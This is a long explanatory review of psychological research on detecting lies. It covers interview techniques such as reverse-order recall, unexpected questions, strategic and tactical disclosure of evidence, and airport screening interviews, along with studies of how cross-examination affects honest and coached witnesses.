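An informed observer who decides alone is wrong about one time in four. How often her accusations are right depends, as before, on how common lies are. Suppose she correctly judges 76% of truths and 76% of lies, and hears 1,000 statements, of which 100 are lies. She catches 76 of the lies but also accuses 216 truth tellers, so only 26% of her accusations are correct. That is about twice the 12% for an unaided judge, but still a poor basis for an arrest.

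She could accuse only when she is very sure, but she would then miss most liars. If her impressions of liars and truth tellers follow bell curves, her accuracy of 76% corresponds to a d′ of about 1.4. She would have to let more than 80 of every hundred liars go to accuse no more than one truth teller in a hundred. Brennen and Magnussen report a similar calculation for Criteria-Based Content Analysis. Evaluators who limited false accusations to 1% would catch fewer than 9% of lies, and to catch 95% of lies they would have to disbelieve 75% of true statements.

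Even the 76% for informed observers may be too high. Mac Giolla and Luke found signs of publication bias and large differences between studies. Their corrected figure of 55% covers all observers, so it does not show how much publication bias inflated the figure for informed ones. Informed observers may also have benefited from judging several statements in a row. Mac Giolla and Luke called the result promising and remained optimistic about future research, but Brennen and Magnussen concluded from the same evidence that the approach was not ready for police use.

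Information about cues can have a much larger effect than this in a single experiment. Brennen and Magnussen describe a study in which experienced American police officers spent eight hours learning how to interpret the details of a statement. They were barely better than chance before the training and right about 90% of the time afterwards. The statements came from a method called Assessment Criteria Indicative of Deception, in which an interviewer asks people to recall an event in different orders or from different perspectives and to answer yes-or-no questions. However, the officers listened to recordings instead of conducting interviews, and a single laboratory has produced much of the evidence for the method.

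### Which cues should a judge look for?

An informed observer needs a cue that she can use while the person is talking. Police officers and other practitioners have told Vrij's group that they can't use the amount of detail, one of the better cues, because they can't count details during an interview and don't know how many an honest person would give. *The Relationship between Complications, Common Knowledge Details and Self-handicapping Strategies and Veracity* (Vrij, Palena and colleagues, 2021) therefore pooled studies of three cues that are easier to notice.

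A complication is anything that makes a story less simple, such as missing a friend at first because he was waiting at another entrance. Common knowledge details are things anyone could say about an event, such as having spent a couple of hours at the museum. A self-handicapping strategy is an excuse for having little to report, such as saying that a bungee jump was over too quickly to describe. Truth tellers should give more complications, while liars should give more common knowledge details and excuses. A judge who looks for all three has signs of both lying and honesty, and doesn't have to guess how much detail is enough.

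The differences were in the expected direction. Complications were the best cue, with a d of 0.51 to 0.62 depending on whether the researchers counted the first account, the second or both. The d for total details was 0.28 to 0.45. Liars used the other two cues more, with a d of 0.37 to 0.50.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the 76% accuracy of informed observers. Someone who judged only by complications would be right about 60% to 62% of the time. A single cue would need a d of about 1.4, more than twice as large, to reach 76%. Informed observers may combine several cues, and the cues in their experiments may have been unusually strong. Experiments in which informed observers did well may also have been more likely to be published.

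The meta-analysis also gives reason to doubt that special interview techniques help. Vrij, Palena and colleagues compared studies that used one, such as the model statement, with studies that did not, and found about the same differences between liars and truth tellers. If that is right, observers could look for complications in an ordinary interview. But the comparison had only 18 samples for complications and fewer for the other cues, so it could have missed a moderate benefit.

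Results for the model statement have also varied. A 2019 experiment by Sharon Leal, Vrij and others repeated part of an earlier one, this time with Arab interviewees. The model statement did not have the distinctive effect on truth tellers that it had in the earlier one, according to *Aldert Vrij*, a list of publications from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats.

### Telling a plan in reverse order

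Airport and border staff care more about what a traveller intends to do than about what they have done. In *A reverse order interview does not aid deception detection regarding intentions*, Fenn, McGuire and colleagues (2015) tested whether the reverse-order technique helps detect lies about plans.

Researchers gave 19 students ten minutes to plan a trip to the university library. Nine were to find a book and a periodical on a government topic. The other ten were to steal them, and the researchers suggested preparing a cover story. Somebody stopped the students before they reached the library and took them to an interview. The interviewer had roughly half of each group describe what they had planned to do over the next 15 minutes, starting with the first place they meant to visit. The others had to start with the last place and work back.

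After watching the recordings, which lasted just under a minute each, 145 people recruited online decided who was lying. With the normal order, they correctly judged 47% of the truth tellers and 36% of the liars. With the reverse order, they correctly judged 37% of the truth tellers and 40% of the liars. The reverse order made observers more inclined to say "lie" but no better at telling liars from truth tellers.

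The observers also rated how hard each person seemed to be thinking, on a scale from 1 to 7. Reverse order raised the average for truth tellers from 4.0 to 4.7, but for liars only from 3.6 to 3.9. Another 84 people, who did not know the study was about lying, rated ten kinds of behaviour in the recordings. They too thought the truth tellers were working harder than the liars, and they found the liars more confident and convincing. An observer who took visible effort as a sign of lying would therefore have done worse than chance, which may explain why accuracy was below 50% with both orders.

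Fenn and colleagues suggest that describing a plan takes effort even for people telling the truth. People describing yesterday's trip can draw on stored details, but people describing a future trip have to put it together from pieces of earlier ones. If truth tellers are already making that effort, a harder interview will burden them as well.

The liars in this experiment may also have had an unusually easy task. They really were going to the library to get a book and a periodical, and only had to leave out that they meant to steal them. They later rated their own truthfulness at 3 on average, on a scale from 1 (nothing but lies) to 7 (nothing but the truth). Leaving something out requires little invention, so lying may not have taken much extra effort for the interview to expose. Real smugglers often have the same advantage, since they really are planning to board the plane.

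The experiment's main weakness is that only four truth tellers gave their accounts in reverse order. If two of them happened to be anxious people, they could have produced most of the difference. The experiment is a good reason not to assume that a technique designed for questions about past events will work for plans, but it cannot show how much the technique harms honest travellers in general.

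A traveller questioned by an officer in a foreign language could face a similar difficulty. In the timing experiments that Verschuere and colleagues pooled, using a foreign language narrowed the gap between truths and lies (g = −0.56) more than doing a second task did (g = −0.13). The foreign-language result comes from only three experiments, none of which involved telling a story.

If load can fail by being too light or too heavy, its advocates can explain almost any result after the fact. *A Metascientific Empirical Review of Cognitive Load Lie Detection* (Neequaye, 2022) found a related problem in how 24 publications justified the idea that extra load exposes liars. Researchers kept reusing the same set of justifications, but not systematically, so it is unclear which one an experiment would have to refute. This protects the hypothesis from severe tests, those it would probably fail if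 it were false. Advocates could meet the criticism by stating before an experiment how much load should help and at what point it should start to hurt.

### Questions the liar did not expect

Most studies of unexpected questions analysed transcripts afterwards. Parkhouse and Ormerod instead tested whether the interviewer can tell, on the spot, who is lying. Sixty students at the University of Sussex spent five minutes planning and then moved box files between two campus buildings. Sixty others received the same instructions and a map, but stayed where they were and spent five minutes preparing to claim they had done it. Every student could earn an extra £5 by convincing the interviewer.

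Ten doctoral students each conducted twelve interviews from a fixed list of ten questions. The first five were always general, such as what route the person had taken. The last five were either all general, all about planning (for example, what the person would have done if the main door had been locked) or all about space and time. In the space and time version, interviewers asked where the boxes were in relation to the door and had the person describe the whole task in reverse order, so this version combined two of the cognitive techniques.

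In a second experiment, 111 visitors to a university open day read transcripts of the last five questions and answers. Both groups judged whether each person was lying.

| Type of question | Interviewers: truths | Interviewers: lies | Interviewers: overall | Readers: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 75% | 20% | 48% | 52% |
| Planning | 60% | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| Space and time | 75% | 55% | 65% | 68% |

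Overall, the interviewers were right 54% of the time, the usual figure for people who only watch. The type of question made no statistically significant difference to their accuracy. Parkhouse and Ormerod concluded that the benefits of unexpected questions seem limited to people who study the interview afterwards.

The figures in the table suggest a more favourable reading, at least for questions about space and time. Interviewers who asked them were right 65% of the time, almost as often as readers (68%). Only the readers' result was clearly better than chance, but there were just 40 interviews of this type, and the interviewers' 26 correct verdicts are compatible with a true accuracy of about 50% to 80%. The experiment was too small to show whether interviewers benefit less than readers.

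The paper gives stronger evidence against the theory that unexpected questions work by overloading liars. Liars found the interviews much harder than truth tellers did, rating their difficulty 4.5 out of 7 against 2.3. Unexpected questions were harder than general ones for both groups, but the added difficulty was no greater for liars. If these questions help a judge, it is probably for some other reason.

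Questions about planning did little to help anyone detect lies. Parkhouse and Ormerod suggest that this is because a liar can reason as well as an honest person about what they would have done, or why. Reasoning is less help with a question about the layout of a room, because few people can work that out if they have never entered it.

The cues judges focus on may matter as much as the questions asked. Interviewers who gave more reasons based on what the person had said were more accurate, although this explained only about 5% of the variation in accuracy. Many interviewers also relied on body language or a nervous manner. The readers had only the words, which may have kept them from being distracted by those cues.

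### What liars can do once they know the method

Mac Giolla and Luke listed countermeasures, the steps a liar can take to defeat a method, among the important practical questions on which research was lacking. The liars in most experiments are students who learn a few minutes beforehand that they will have to lie, and nobody tells them how the interview works. A professional criminal could find out by reading the same articles as the police.

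The closest evidence comes from Suchotzki and colleagues, who found that people who know how a timing test works, or how to beat it, can hide most of the delay in their lies. The effect on interviews could be smaller, because slowing down answers on a computer is easier than improving a story in front of a detective.

Extra mental load may even help liars. Verschuere and colleagues point out that people can beat a polygraph test by doing mental arithmetic during it, and a second task in an interview might similarly take a suspect's mind off the lie. The reverse-order technique looks easy to prepare for, since a liar who expects it can practise telling his story backwards, and a short invented story has few steps to rearrange.

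A liar who knows which cues the judge is looking for can supply them. It is easy to invent a complication, such as a friend waiting at the wrong entrance, and a liar who describes a real visit from another day will have plenty of complications and details to offer. Brennen and Magnussen expect reasonably sophisticated suspects to learn the criteria used in Assessment Criteria Indicative of Deception. Judges who trust those cues would then be more likely to believe a prepared liar than a truthful person who speaks briefly.

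Unexpected questions are harder to defeat in this way, because a burglar who knows that a detective will ask about the layout of the cinema would still have to go there beforehand to learn it. But he may get away with a confident guess if the detective has never been there either.

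## Does questioning work better when the answers can be checked?

The finding that people usually discover real lies later, rather than from the liar's behaviour, goes back to a 2002 study by Hee Sun Park, Levine and three colleagues. They asked students to recall a lie they had detected and say how they had detected it. Typically somebody else had told them, they had come across physical evidence, the liar had confessed, or the story had clashed with something they already knew, as Sánchez and Masip (2020) recount in *Do people detect deception the way they think they do?*

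Sánchez and Masip's own results were less clear-cut. They asked 70 students how they thought lies could be detected, and then how they had detected lies in their own lives. Of the 26 who described a particular lie, only 19% had mentioned evidence, other people's reports or similar information when stating their beliefs, but 73% mentioned it when describing the real case. However, 81% also mentioned behaviour, and they listed more behavioural signs (3.1 on average) than pieces of other information (1.8). These counts may exaggerate the role of behaviour. A student who saw his brother blush and look away, and then found the missing money in his brother's drawer, would have listed two behavioural signs and one piece of evidence, although the money proved the lie. Students can also recall only lies they discovered, so these studies don't show how many they missed.

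Police often have some evidence before an interview, so they could check a suspect's story on the spot, but having the evidence doesn't seem to be enough. In the experiment described earlier, the thirty officers who questioned students playing suspects had a case file and a map of the area. They averaged almost 22 years' experience and were right 56.7% of the time, according to Hartwig (2005), in *Interrogating to detect deception and truth*. Hartwig pointed out that interrogation manuals gave little advice on how to use evidence, and that some recommended disclosing it at the start. The researcher Richard Leo analysed 182 interrogations and found that American detectives typically did so.

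### Holding the evidence back

Hartwig and her colleagues Pär Anders Granhag and Leif Strömwall developed a different approach, the strategic use of evidence (SUE). The interviewer holds back the evidence until she has an account from the suspect to compare with it. Suppose somebody steals a wallet from a coat in a café. The police find the wallet empty in a nearby bin, with a fingerprint that matches a customer called Martin.

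Before the interview, the detective lists the innocent ways Martin's fingerprint could have got onto the wallet. He might have picked it up from the floor, or he might know the owner and have handled it on another day. She then asks him, without mentioning the wallet, to describe his afternoon in his own words. He says he drank a coffee, read the paper and went home.

Next she asks questions that cover each innocent explanation, without revealing why she is asking. Did he go near the coats? Did he find anything, or pick up anything that wasn't his? Does he know any of the other customers? Martin says no each time. She tells him about the fingerprint only after he has answered, and then asks him to explain it. He can no longer say that he found the wallet on the floor without contradicting himself.

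If she had begun with the fingerprint, Martin could have said at once that he found the wallet on the floor and left it on the counter. That story would have fit everything she knew, so she would have had to decide whether to believe him based on his manner and the quality of his story.

An innocent customer who picked up the wallet has little reason to leave that out, because his main risk is that the detective won't learn what happened. A thief risks being found out. *The shift-of-strategy (SoS) approach* (2022), which reviews research on suspects' tactics, describes guilty people as fitting what they say to what they think the interviewer already knows. When they think the interviewer knows nothing, they tend to keep the story short and leave out anything incriminating. This often leads to a statement-evidence inconsistency, a contradiction between what the suspect says and the evidence.

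Interviews with 82 students who had played suspects support this account. Hartwig found that 60.5% of the liars had planned a strategy before the interview, compared with 37.5% of the truth tellers. The liars' strategies varied, but truth tellers most often said that they had simply told the truth as it happened. Of the truth tellers, 83% expected the interviewer to believe them, compared with 51% of the liars. Many truth tellers said, in effect, that they were innocent and it showed. When the interviewer had no training in the method, 81% of truth tellers expected to be believed, but the interviewers believed only 57%.

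### Does it make judges more accurate?

Hartwig, Granhag and colleagues first tested the timing of disclosure by itself, in *Detecting Deception Via Strategic Disclosure of Evidence* (2005). Some students stole money from a briefcase in a shop, while others went to the same shop on an errand that required them to touch the briefcase. A witness had seen every suspect in the shop, and every suspect's fingerprints were on the briefcase, so the evidence was true of the innocent as well as the guilty. An interviewer revealed this evidence either at the start of the interview or at the end.

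When the interviewer revealed the evidence at the start, liars and truth tellers mentioned it equally often and rarely contradicted it. When she kept it until the end, liars mentioned fewer of the incriminating facts and contradicted more of them. Other students watched the recordings of 58 suspects and judged who was lying. Those who watched interviews with late disclosure were right 61.7% of the time, compared with 42.9% for those who watched interviews with early disclosure.

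The improvement came mostly from catching liars. Observers of late disclosure correctly judged 67.6% of the lies but, based on the figures in Hartwig's thesis, only 53.8% of the truths. The sample was also small, with 116 observers. The percentages are consistent with each observer giving one verdict, with 37 of 60 correct for late disclosure and 24 of 56 for early disclosure. A score of 37 out of 60 is compatible with a true accuracy between 49% and 73%.

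People judged much more accurately when they had also learned to question suspects this way. In a 2006 study, half of 82 police trainees took a course of about three hours. They learned to find the incriminating facts in a case file, ask for a free account, and then ask about those facts without disclosing them. If a witness had seen the suspect's car near the crime, for example, they were to ask whether he owned a car, what it looked like and where he had driven it that day. Each trainee then questioned one student about a mock theft. The trained group was right 85.4% of the time, compared with 56.1% for the untrained group. The trained group was equally accurate about liars and truth tellers.

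Liars rated the interviews as more demanding than truth tellers did when the interviewer had taken the course, but not when she hadn't. Strategic questioning therefore seems to burden liars more than honest people, which techniques such as having suspects tell their story backwards do not reliably do. The trainees' high score comes from a single experiment in which 41 people made one decision each. They got 35 right, which is compatible with a true accuracy of about 72% to 93%. Even 72% is far above 54%, though some of the gain may come from the extra effort that any training encourages.

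American law enforcement officers who were taught the method did less well than the police trainees. Fifty-nine officers each questioned someone who had either committed a simulated security breach or done something harmless. Those who had learned the method were right 65% of the time, and the others 43%. With about thirty officers in each group, the trained officers' true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 80%. The untrained officers were also unusually inaccurate, as the comparison group had been in the first experiment. Compared with the usual accuracy of 54%, the gain is about 11 points for the American officers, 8 for the student observers and 31 for the police trainees.

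The Japanese detectives described earlier did no better when they presented evidence after hearing a man's account. But the comparison groups also heard the account before asking about the facts, so they were partly using the same method.

### Revealing the evidence piece by piece

A detective can reveal the fingerprint in steps. She could first tell Martin that she has information that he was near the coats, then that he handled something there, and finally that his fingerprint is on the wallet. If he changes his story at each step to fit what he has just heard, he contradicts himself as well as the evidence. Granhag, Stromwall and colleagues (2013), in *Eliciting Cues to Deception by Tactical Disclosure of Evidence*, tested this with 195 guilty or innocent mock suspects in a theft. Interviewers revealed the evidence early, late, or late and in steps of increasing strength and precision.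 The difference in contradictions between guilty and innocent suspects was smallest with early disclosure and largest with the steps. The researchers counted contradictions but did not measure whether anyone judged the suspects correctly.

The same distinction matters in the meta-analyses. Hartwig, Granhag and Luke pooled the early research in 2014, and *A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (Oleszkiewicz and Watson, 2020) updated the part that compared late with early disclosure. Both teams measured how often suspects contradicted the evidence. Oleszkiewicz and Watson found that guilty suspects did so more often than innocent ones, and that the guilty did so more often when interviewers disclosed the evidence late or gradually rather than early.

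Oleszkiewicz and Watson also found signs that smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so they advised considerable caution about the size of some effects. The direction seems more secure, since Polman, Luther and colleagues (2024) also found that late disclosure increased contradictions. In *Examining the effects of evidence disclosure timing and strength on information inconsistencies*, they interviewed by video call 101 people who were playing thieves. Late disclosure did not harm the rapport between interviewer and suspect, but it did not draw out more new information either.

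Polman and colleagues also varied the strength of the evidence and found no clear effect. Participants did not consistently see the supposedly strong evidence as stronger, so this doesn't show that strength is unimportant. Every participant was guilty, so the experiment can't show how innocent people would have responded.

*The shift-of-strategy (SoS) approach* cites an estimate that liars and truth tellers differ by d = 1.83 (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 2.32) in how much they contradict the evidence when interviewers use SUE. The figure for a typical behavioural cue is 0.10. If the contradictions follow bell curves, a judge using only them would be right about 82% of the time. The trained police trainees came close to that, but the student observers and the American officers did considerably worse, so judges may often miss the contradictions or give them too little weight. The estimate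 may also be too high, because it comes from the kind of small studies that Oleszkiewicz and Watson warned about.

### Too much evidence at the end

The British psychologists Coral Dando and Ray Bull proposed a variation called the tactical use of evidence. The suspect gives a free account, as in SUE, but the interviewer then raises one piece of evidence at a time, asks the suspect to explain it, and challenges or accepts the explanation before moving on. An innocent person can therefore clear up a misunderstanding straight away, and the interviewer doesn't have to keep the whole story and all the evidence in mind until the end.

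In *Improving Professional Observers' Veracity Judgements by Tactical Interviewing*, Sandham, Dando and colleagues (2020) compared the two methods using a board game in which students bought materials to build an Olympic stadium. Some secretly played terrorists who planned to blow it up, and had to claim afterwards that they were builders. An experienced police interviewer questioned all 151 players, using an average of 11.7 pieces of information about each one's moves and purchases. With each player, he either raised these one at a time, revealed them all towards the end as in SUE, or revealed them all at the start.

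Thirty British police officers then each watched 12 of the recordings and judged who was lying. Their results closely match those of two earlier studies by the same research group, one with police investigators trained in each method and one with members of the public watching recordings.

| Judges | One piece at a time | All near the end | All at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained investigators (2011) | 71% | 48% | 50% |
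| Members of the public (2015) | 71% | 49% | 49% |
| Police officers watching recordings (2020) | 68% | 51% | 48% |

The figures for 2011 and 2015 are averages of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on truths. In both studies, investigators who revealed all the evidence near the end were the least likely to believe truth tellers. They believed only 42% of them, compared with 74% for investigators who raised the evidence piece by piece.

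The amount of evidence may explain why these results seem to contradict the police trainees' 85%. The suspects in Hartwig's experiments faced only a few pieces of evidence, such as a witness statement and a fingerprint, which an honest person can easily explain. A player confronted with a dozen facts about a game at the end of an interview may have forgotten some of them, and an honest mistake then looks like a lie. A real investigation can produce far more than a dozen facts.

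Each method did well in experiments run by the people who developed it. Hartwig and Granhag found that SUE worked well, and Dando and Bull's group found that their tactical method worked better. One interviewer, trained by Dando and Bull's group, conducted every interview that the police officers watched. If he was less comfortable with one method, that could have affected the results. A team with no stake in either method could settle the matter by testing both with small and large amounts of evidence.

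The officers in the 2020 study were most confident about the interviews that began with the evidence, although they scored lowest on them. Sandham and colleagues suggest that the officers felt confident because early disclosure was the most familiar approach to them.

### Suspects who know the method

A suspect who has read about SUE will expect the detective to be holding back evidence, and may decide that denying everything is risky. In one experiment, *Countermeasures Against the Strategic Use of Evidence Technique*, Luke, Hartwig and two colleagues told some mock suspects which tactics the interviewer was likely to use before questioning them. According to the review in *The shift-of-strategy (SoS) approach*, guilty suspects who realise that the interviewer may have evidence that contradicts them often say more, offering a story that would account for the evidence without admitting guilt.

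If Martin does this, he will volunteer that he picked up a wallet from the floor and left it on the counter. The detective no longer has a contradiction to use against him, so the method is less useful for detecting his lie. But he has told her that he handled the wallet, which she may not have known if the laboratory could not read the fingerprint. She can ask where on the counter he left it and whether the staff saw it there.

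The shift-of-strategy approach checks suspects' answers against evidence, aiming to get new information from them rather than judge whether they are lying. Researchers had 300 people in Sweden carry out a mock act of espionage with three stages, such as stealing documents or collecting a hidden recorder. The interviewer had evidence about the first two stages but none about the third. With some suspects, she calmly pointed out every discrepancy between their account and her evidence as it arose. With others she raised only the serious discrepancies, and with a comparison group she asked direct questions and revealed nothing. Suspects gave more new information when she raised every discrepancy than when she revealed nothing. They apparently learned from the first two stages that she tended to know more than she had revealed, and were more cautious about the third.

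Suspects may also learn what the interviewer knows because British law, as Sandham and colleagues note, requires police to disclose evidence or information before an interview. This gives a guilty person time to invent a story that fits it. If an English detective had to tell Martin's solicitor about the fingerprint beforehand, she would lose most of the benefit of holding it back.

### What can an interviewer do without evidence?

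If the detective has no fingerprint, witness or other facts to compare with Martin's account, she can still ask him for details that she could check later. The verifiability approach assumes that liars want to sound detailed without being found out, so they avoid details that an interviewer can check. A truthful customer might mention that he paid by card just after four and sat next to a neighbour, while a liar is more likely to describe the music and a stranger in a green hat.

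The main meta-analysis, *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* (2020), supports the prediction. In 28 comparisons, truth tellers gave more checkable details than liars (d = 0.49, 95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.74). The difference was much larger when the statement was the suspect's alibi, which is encouraging for police work, but smaller when people had an incentive to appear credible, as real suspects do. The researchers called for larger samples and independent replications.

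At d = 0.49, someone who judged only by the amount of checkable detail would be right about 60% of the time, little better than an unaided judge and far below the 82% that contradictions with evidence would allow. A detective can go further and check the details, for example by phoning the neighbour or asking the bank for the card record. A detail she disproves is much stronger evidence of lying than a low count of checkable details. The approach may therefore help most by getting suspects to commit to facts that she can investigate.

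An airport screener has even less information and no time to make enquiries. Thomas Ormerod and Coral Dando developed an interview for this situation called Controlled Cognitive Engagement. Instead of looking for suspicious behaviour, the screener tests the passenger's account of himself. If he says that he teaches chemistry in Leeds, she might ask how he gets to work or which examinations his pupils take. A real teacher can answer easily. According to Science News' *Right questions could help spot devious air passengers*, liars tend to become less talkative and less informative than truth tellers after a few questions that test their knowledge.

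The test took place at seven large European airports. The researchers randomly assigned 79 of 162 security agents to a week of classes and a week of training on the job, and all but two passed. These agents used the new interview with real passengers on international flights for eight months in 2013, while the other 83 continued to look for suspicious behaviour. Interviews lasted about three minutes with either method. The researchers also sent 204 people with false accounts of themselves through security among the ordinary passengers. World Economic Forum (2014) reports that the agents wore discreet microphones so the researchers could study the interviews.

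Ormerod and Dando (2015) reported in *Finding a Needle in a Haystack* that agents using the new interview caught 66% of these impostors, while those looking for suspicious behaviour caught fewer than 5%. The trial was much more realistic than a laboratory experiment, because the agents were doing their normal jobs and liars were rare. The standard method did poorly, since an agent who stopped one passenger in twenty at random would catch about 5% of the impostors.

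These percentages can't be compared with the 54% from laboratory studies, because they cover only the liars. Whether an airport could use the method depends on how many honest passengers the agents would stop. Suppose that one passenger in a thousand is lying and that agents wrongly stop one honest passenger in a hundred. Among 100,000 passengers, they would catch 66 liars and stop 999 honest people, so only about 6% of those they stopped would be lying. That might be acceptable if the next step is a quick bag search, but not if it makes passengers miss their flights.

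Ormerod and Dando received funding from the British defence ministry, the European Union and the American Department of Homeland Security, and they market the method through their own company. Random assignment of agents protects the comparison from some kinds of bias, but an independent trial would still be useful before airports adopt the method widely.

An interviewer without evidence might pretend to have some. A thief who wore gloves would know that a claim about his fingerprints was false, and could then assume that the detective had no evidence. With less careful suspects, a bluff may well produce confessions, as it did with the students in the cheating experiment who faced false evidence. But pressure also affects innocent people. In *Accusatory and information-gathering interrogation methods and their effects*, Meissner, Redlich and colleagues (2014) found that accusatory interrogation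 increased both true and false confessions compared with direct questioning. They had few independent samples, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

### What if the evidence is wrong?

In a laboratory experiment, the evidence is normally true because the researchers arranged the events. In police work, a witness may mistake one man for another, or a forensic lab may match a fingerprint to the wrong person. If Martin never touched the wallet, he will truthfully deny it each time the detective asks. When she reveals the mistaken match, his honest answers will look like a thief's lies, and her earlier questions will have ruled out any innocent way his fingerprint could have got on the wallet.

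Contradicting the evidence is a stronger sign of lying when the evidence is more reliable. Suppose detectives question 50 thieves and 50 innocent people, and 40 of the thieves contradict the evidence. If the evidence is wrong about 5 of the innocent people, who truthfully contradict it, then 40 of the 45 contradictions come from thieves. If it is wrong about 20 of them, only 40 of the 60 contradictions do, even though the detectives ask the same questions and spot contradictions equally well.

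Interviewers can reduce this risk by assessing the evidence before they use it. In an article for CREST, Marika Madfors, Simon Oleszkiewicz and the former detective Matthew Jones advise interviewers to separate evidence they have examined, such as security footage, from evidence that might exist, such as DNA that the laboratory hasn't yet processed. They also recommend revealing evidence gradually and encouraging the suspect to offer plausible explanations, partly to find out whether the evidence is sound. In an experiment with American investigators, training in this approach made them less likely to bluff, use false evidence or ask leading questions.

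Disclosing wrong evidence early can also make an innocent person's statement unreliable. *Disclosing Evidence in Investigative Interviews*, a review of the research, warns that interviewers who try to overwhelm people into agreeing with the evidence, for example by disclosing too much of it early, often get unreliable statements. An innocent man who is wrongly told that his fingerprint is on a wallet may begin to think he must have touched it, and then explain something that never happened.

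Contradicting accurate evidence is not proof of guilt either. An innocent person may have forgotten touching a wallet, or may have something else to hide. Clemens and Grolig (2019) studied 94 mock suspects who were innocent of the crime under investigation but had been at the scene around the time it happened, half of them to do something else unlawful. *The shift-of-strategy (SoS) approach* cites their work for the point that innocent suspects usually speak openly but may not if they have other information to conceal. A customer who was near the coats to buy drugs would have a strong reason to deny being there. If he did, the detective would be right to conclude from the contradiction that he was lying, but wrong to conclude that he had stolen the wallet.

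## Does cross-examination in court expose lying witnesses?

If the police charge Martin and he testifies at his trial, a prosecutor will question him in front of a jury. In adversarial legal systems, such as those of England and the United States, the side that calls a witness questions him first (direct examination), and the opposing side then cross-examines him. The American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore, whose treatise on evidence dates from 1904, called cross-examination "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth".

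Courts have relied on this view. In Watkins v. Sowders, a case about eyewitnesses who had identified a suspect, the US Supreme Court cited Wigmore and found that cross-examination was enough to test whether an identification was reliable. Many lawyers also believe that cross-examination poses no problem for truthful witnesses. Jurors need this second belief to be at least roughly right, because if cross-examination unsettles honest witnesses as much as liars, they can't judge who is lying by who is shaken.

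### How it differs from an interview

A cross-examiner works for one side, whereas a detective usually wants to find out what happened. *Disorder in the courtroom?*, a review of research on child witnesses (Zajac, O'Neill and Hayne, 2012), describes two aims of cross-examination. The lawyer tries to get the witness to agree with facts that help the lawyer's case, and to discredit the witness or any evidence that harms that case. Neither aim depends on whether the witness is lying, so a lawyer with a guilty client has good reason to discredit an honest witness.

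Cross-examiners also ask different questions from interviewers. Interviewers get the most accurate accounts from open questions such as "Can you tell me everything that happened?", and methods such as SUE begin with one. One legal textbook calls such questions "disastrous" in cross-examination, because the witness might say something that harms the lawyer's case. Cross-examiners mostly ask leading questions, which suggest the answer the lawyer wants, such as "You never got into the front seat at any stage, did you?" They also change the subject without warning. Legal textbooks recommend this for the other side's witnesses, but advise lawyers to take their own witnesses through events in order.

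Witnesses in court have usually told their story before and had time to prepare. Preparation can make even a mistaken witness more convincing. In a 1981 experiment by Gary Wells and colleagues, people watched a staged theft and tried to pick out the thief from photographs. The researchers told half of them to rehearse their answers because a defence lawyer would try to discredit them. Among the witnesses who had picked the wrong person, those who rehearsed were significantly more confident under cross-examination.

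Jurors mostly watch and listen, like the students in lie-detection experiments, who are right about 54% of the time. Jurors depend on the lawyers to ask whatever would help them decide.

### What happens to honest witnesses

Zajac and colleagues' review describes transcripts of real trials in which children aged 5 to 13 testified that they had been sexually abused. Under cross-examination, 75% of the children changed at least one part of their testimony, and some withdrew the allegation altogether. Many of the changes followed a leading question that challenged the child's credibility. But researchers don't know what happened to the children, so they can't tell from the transcripts whether the children were correcting mistakes or abandoning true statements.

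In an experiment published in 2003, Rachel Zajac and Harlene Hayne took 5- and 6-year-olds on a surprise trip to a police station, where the children did things such as having their fingerprints taken. The researchers gave half of the children misleading information about the visit. Six weeks later, an interviewer asked each child to describe the visit in their own words, then asked four yes-or-no questions, and recorded the answers on video.

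Eight months after that, the children watched their own videos, and an interviewer tried to talk them out of all four answers, right or wrong. She first confirmed what the child had said, then asked a string of leading, confusing or irrelevant questions. Finally, she gave a reason for not believing the answer, often one taken from a court transcript. For example, she might say, "I don't think that you did get to try on handcuffs", and suggest that somebody had told the child to say so.

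Of these children, 85% changed at least one answer, and they were as likely to change a correct answer as an incorrect one. Even among children who had heard nothing misleading, accuracy fell by about 20%. Fading memory over the eight months does not seem to be the main explanation, because accuracy also fell in a later, similar experiment when the cross-examination came within three days of the first interview.

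Older children did somewhat better. When Zajac and Hayne repeated the procedure with 9- and 10-year-olds, the children changed incorrect answers more often than correct ones. But they still changed more than 40% of their correct answers and became less accurate overall.

Adults also change their testimony under cross-examination. Valentine and Maras (2011), in *The effect of cross-examination on the accuracy of adult eyewitness testimony*, showed people a video of a mock crime and asked what they remembered. Half had discussed the video with another participant and picked up false information. About four weeks later, a trainee barrister cross-examined everyone. The researchers told the barrister that it would help the imaginary client if the witness changed their testimony on four particular points, and let the barrister use any techniques that would be normal in court.

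Under this questioning, 73% of the witnesses changed their answer on at least one of the four points, though none changed all four. They changed correct answers as well as incorrect ones, and their statements became 26% less accurate. These were honest people trying to remember a video they had seen once, a month earlier. Someone testifying about an assault on herself might be less likely to change her answers.

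Some wrong answers in court may come from the wording of the question rather than from doubt. In one experiment by Mark Kebbell and colleagues, people who had watched a video of an assault answered either simple questions or questions such as "Is it not true that the woman did not go into the house?" The second group was 41% less accurate. A juror who hears a confused "yes" to a question like this may mistake it for a contradiction.

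### What happens to liars

These results would matter less if liars backed down much more often than honest witnesses. Backing down would then be a useful sign of lying, as hedging was in the quiz example.

Fogliati and Bussey (2015) compared truthful and coached witnesses in *The effects of cross-examination on children's coached reports*. They staged an event for 149 children, most of them about 6 or 9 years old. One group saw somebody do something wrong and received no coaching. The researchers coached a second group, who also saw it, to deny it, and a third group, who saw nothing wrong, to say that they had. All the children went through a direct examination, followed by either a second direct examination or a cross-examination.

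Most of the children coached to lie did so in the first interview. Cross-examination then got the truth out of more of them than a second direct examination did, so merely asking again does not explain the result. This supports Wigmore. However, cross-examination also led uncoached children to take back true allegations and made the children less accurate about harmless parts of the event.

Zajac, Irvine and colleagues (2016), in *The Diagnostic Value of Children's Responses to Cross-Examination Questioning*, tested whether a child's answers under cross-examination show who is lying. Children aged 6 to 11 played computer games with a parent. Half of the parents secretly worked with the researchers and coached their children to say that two activities had taken place when they had not. For the other half, the activities did take place. The researchers kept the 56 children who said in a first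 interview that both activities had happened, so that liars and truth tellers started with the same story. An interviewer then questioned them again, using both neutral questions and cross-examination-style challenges.

The challenges made the liars more accurate and the truth tellers less accurate by a corresponding amount, so the answers did not distinguish the two groups. Neutral questions did not help either, because children tended to repeat what they had said before, whether or not it was true.

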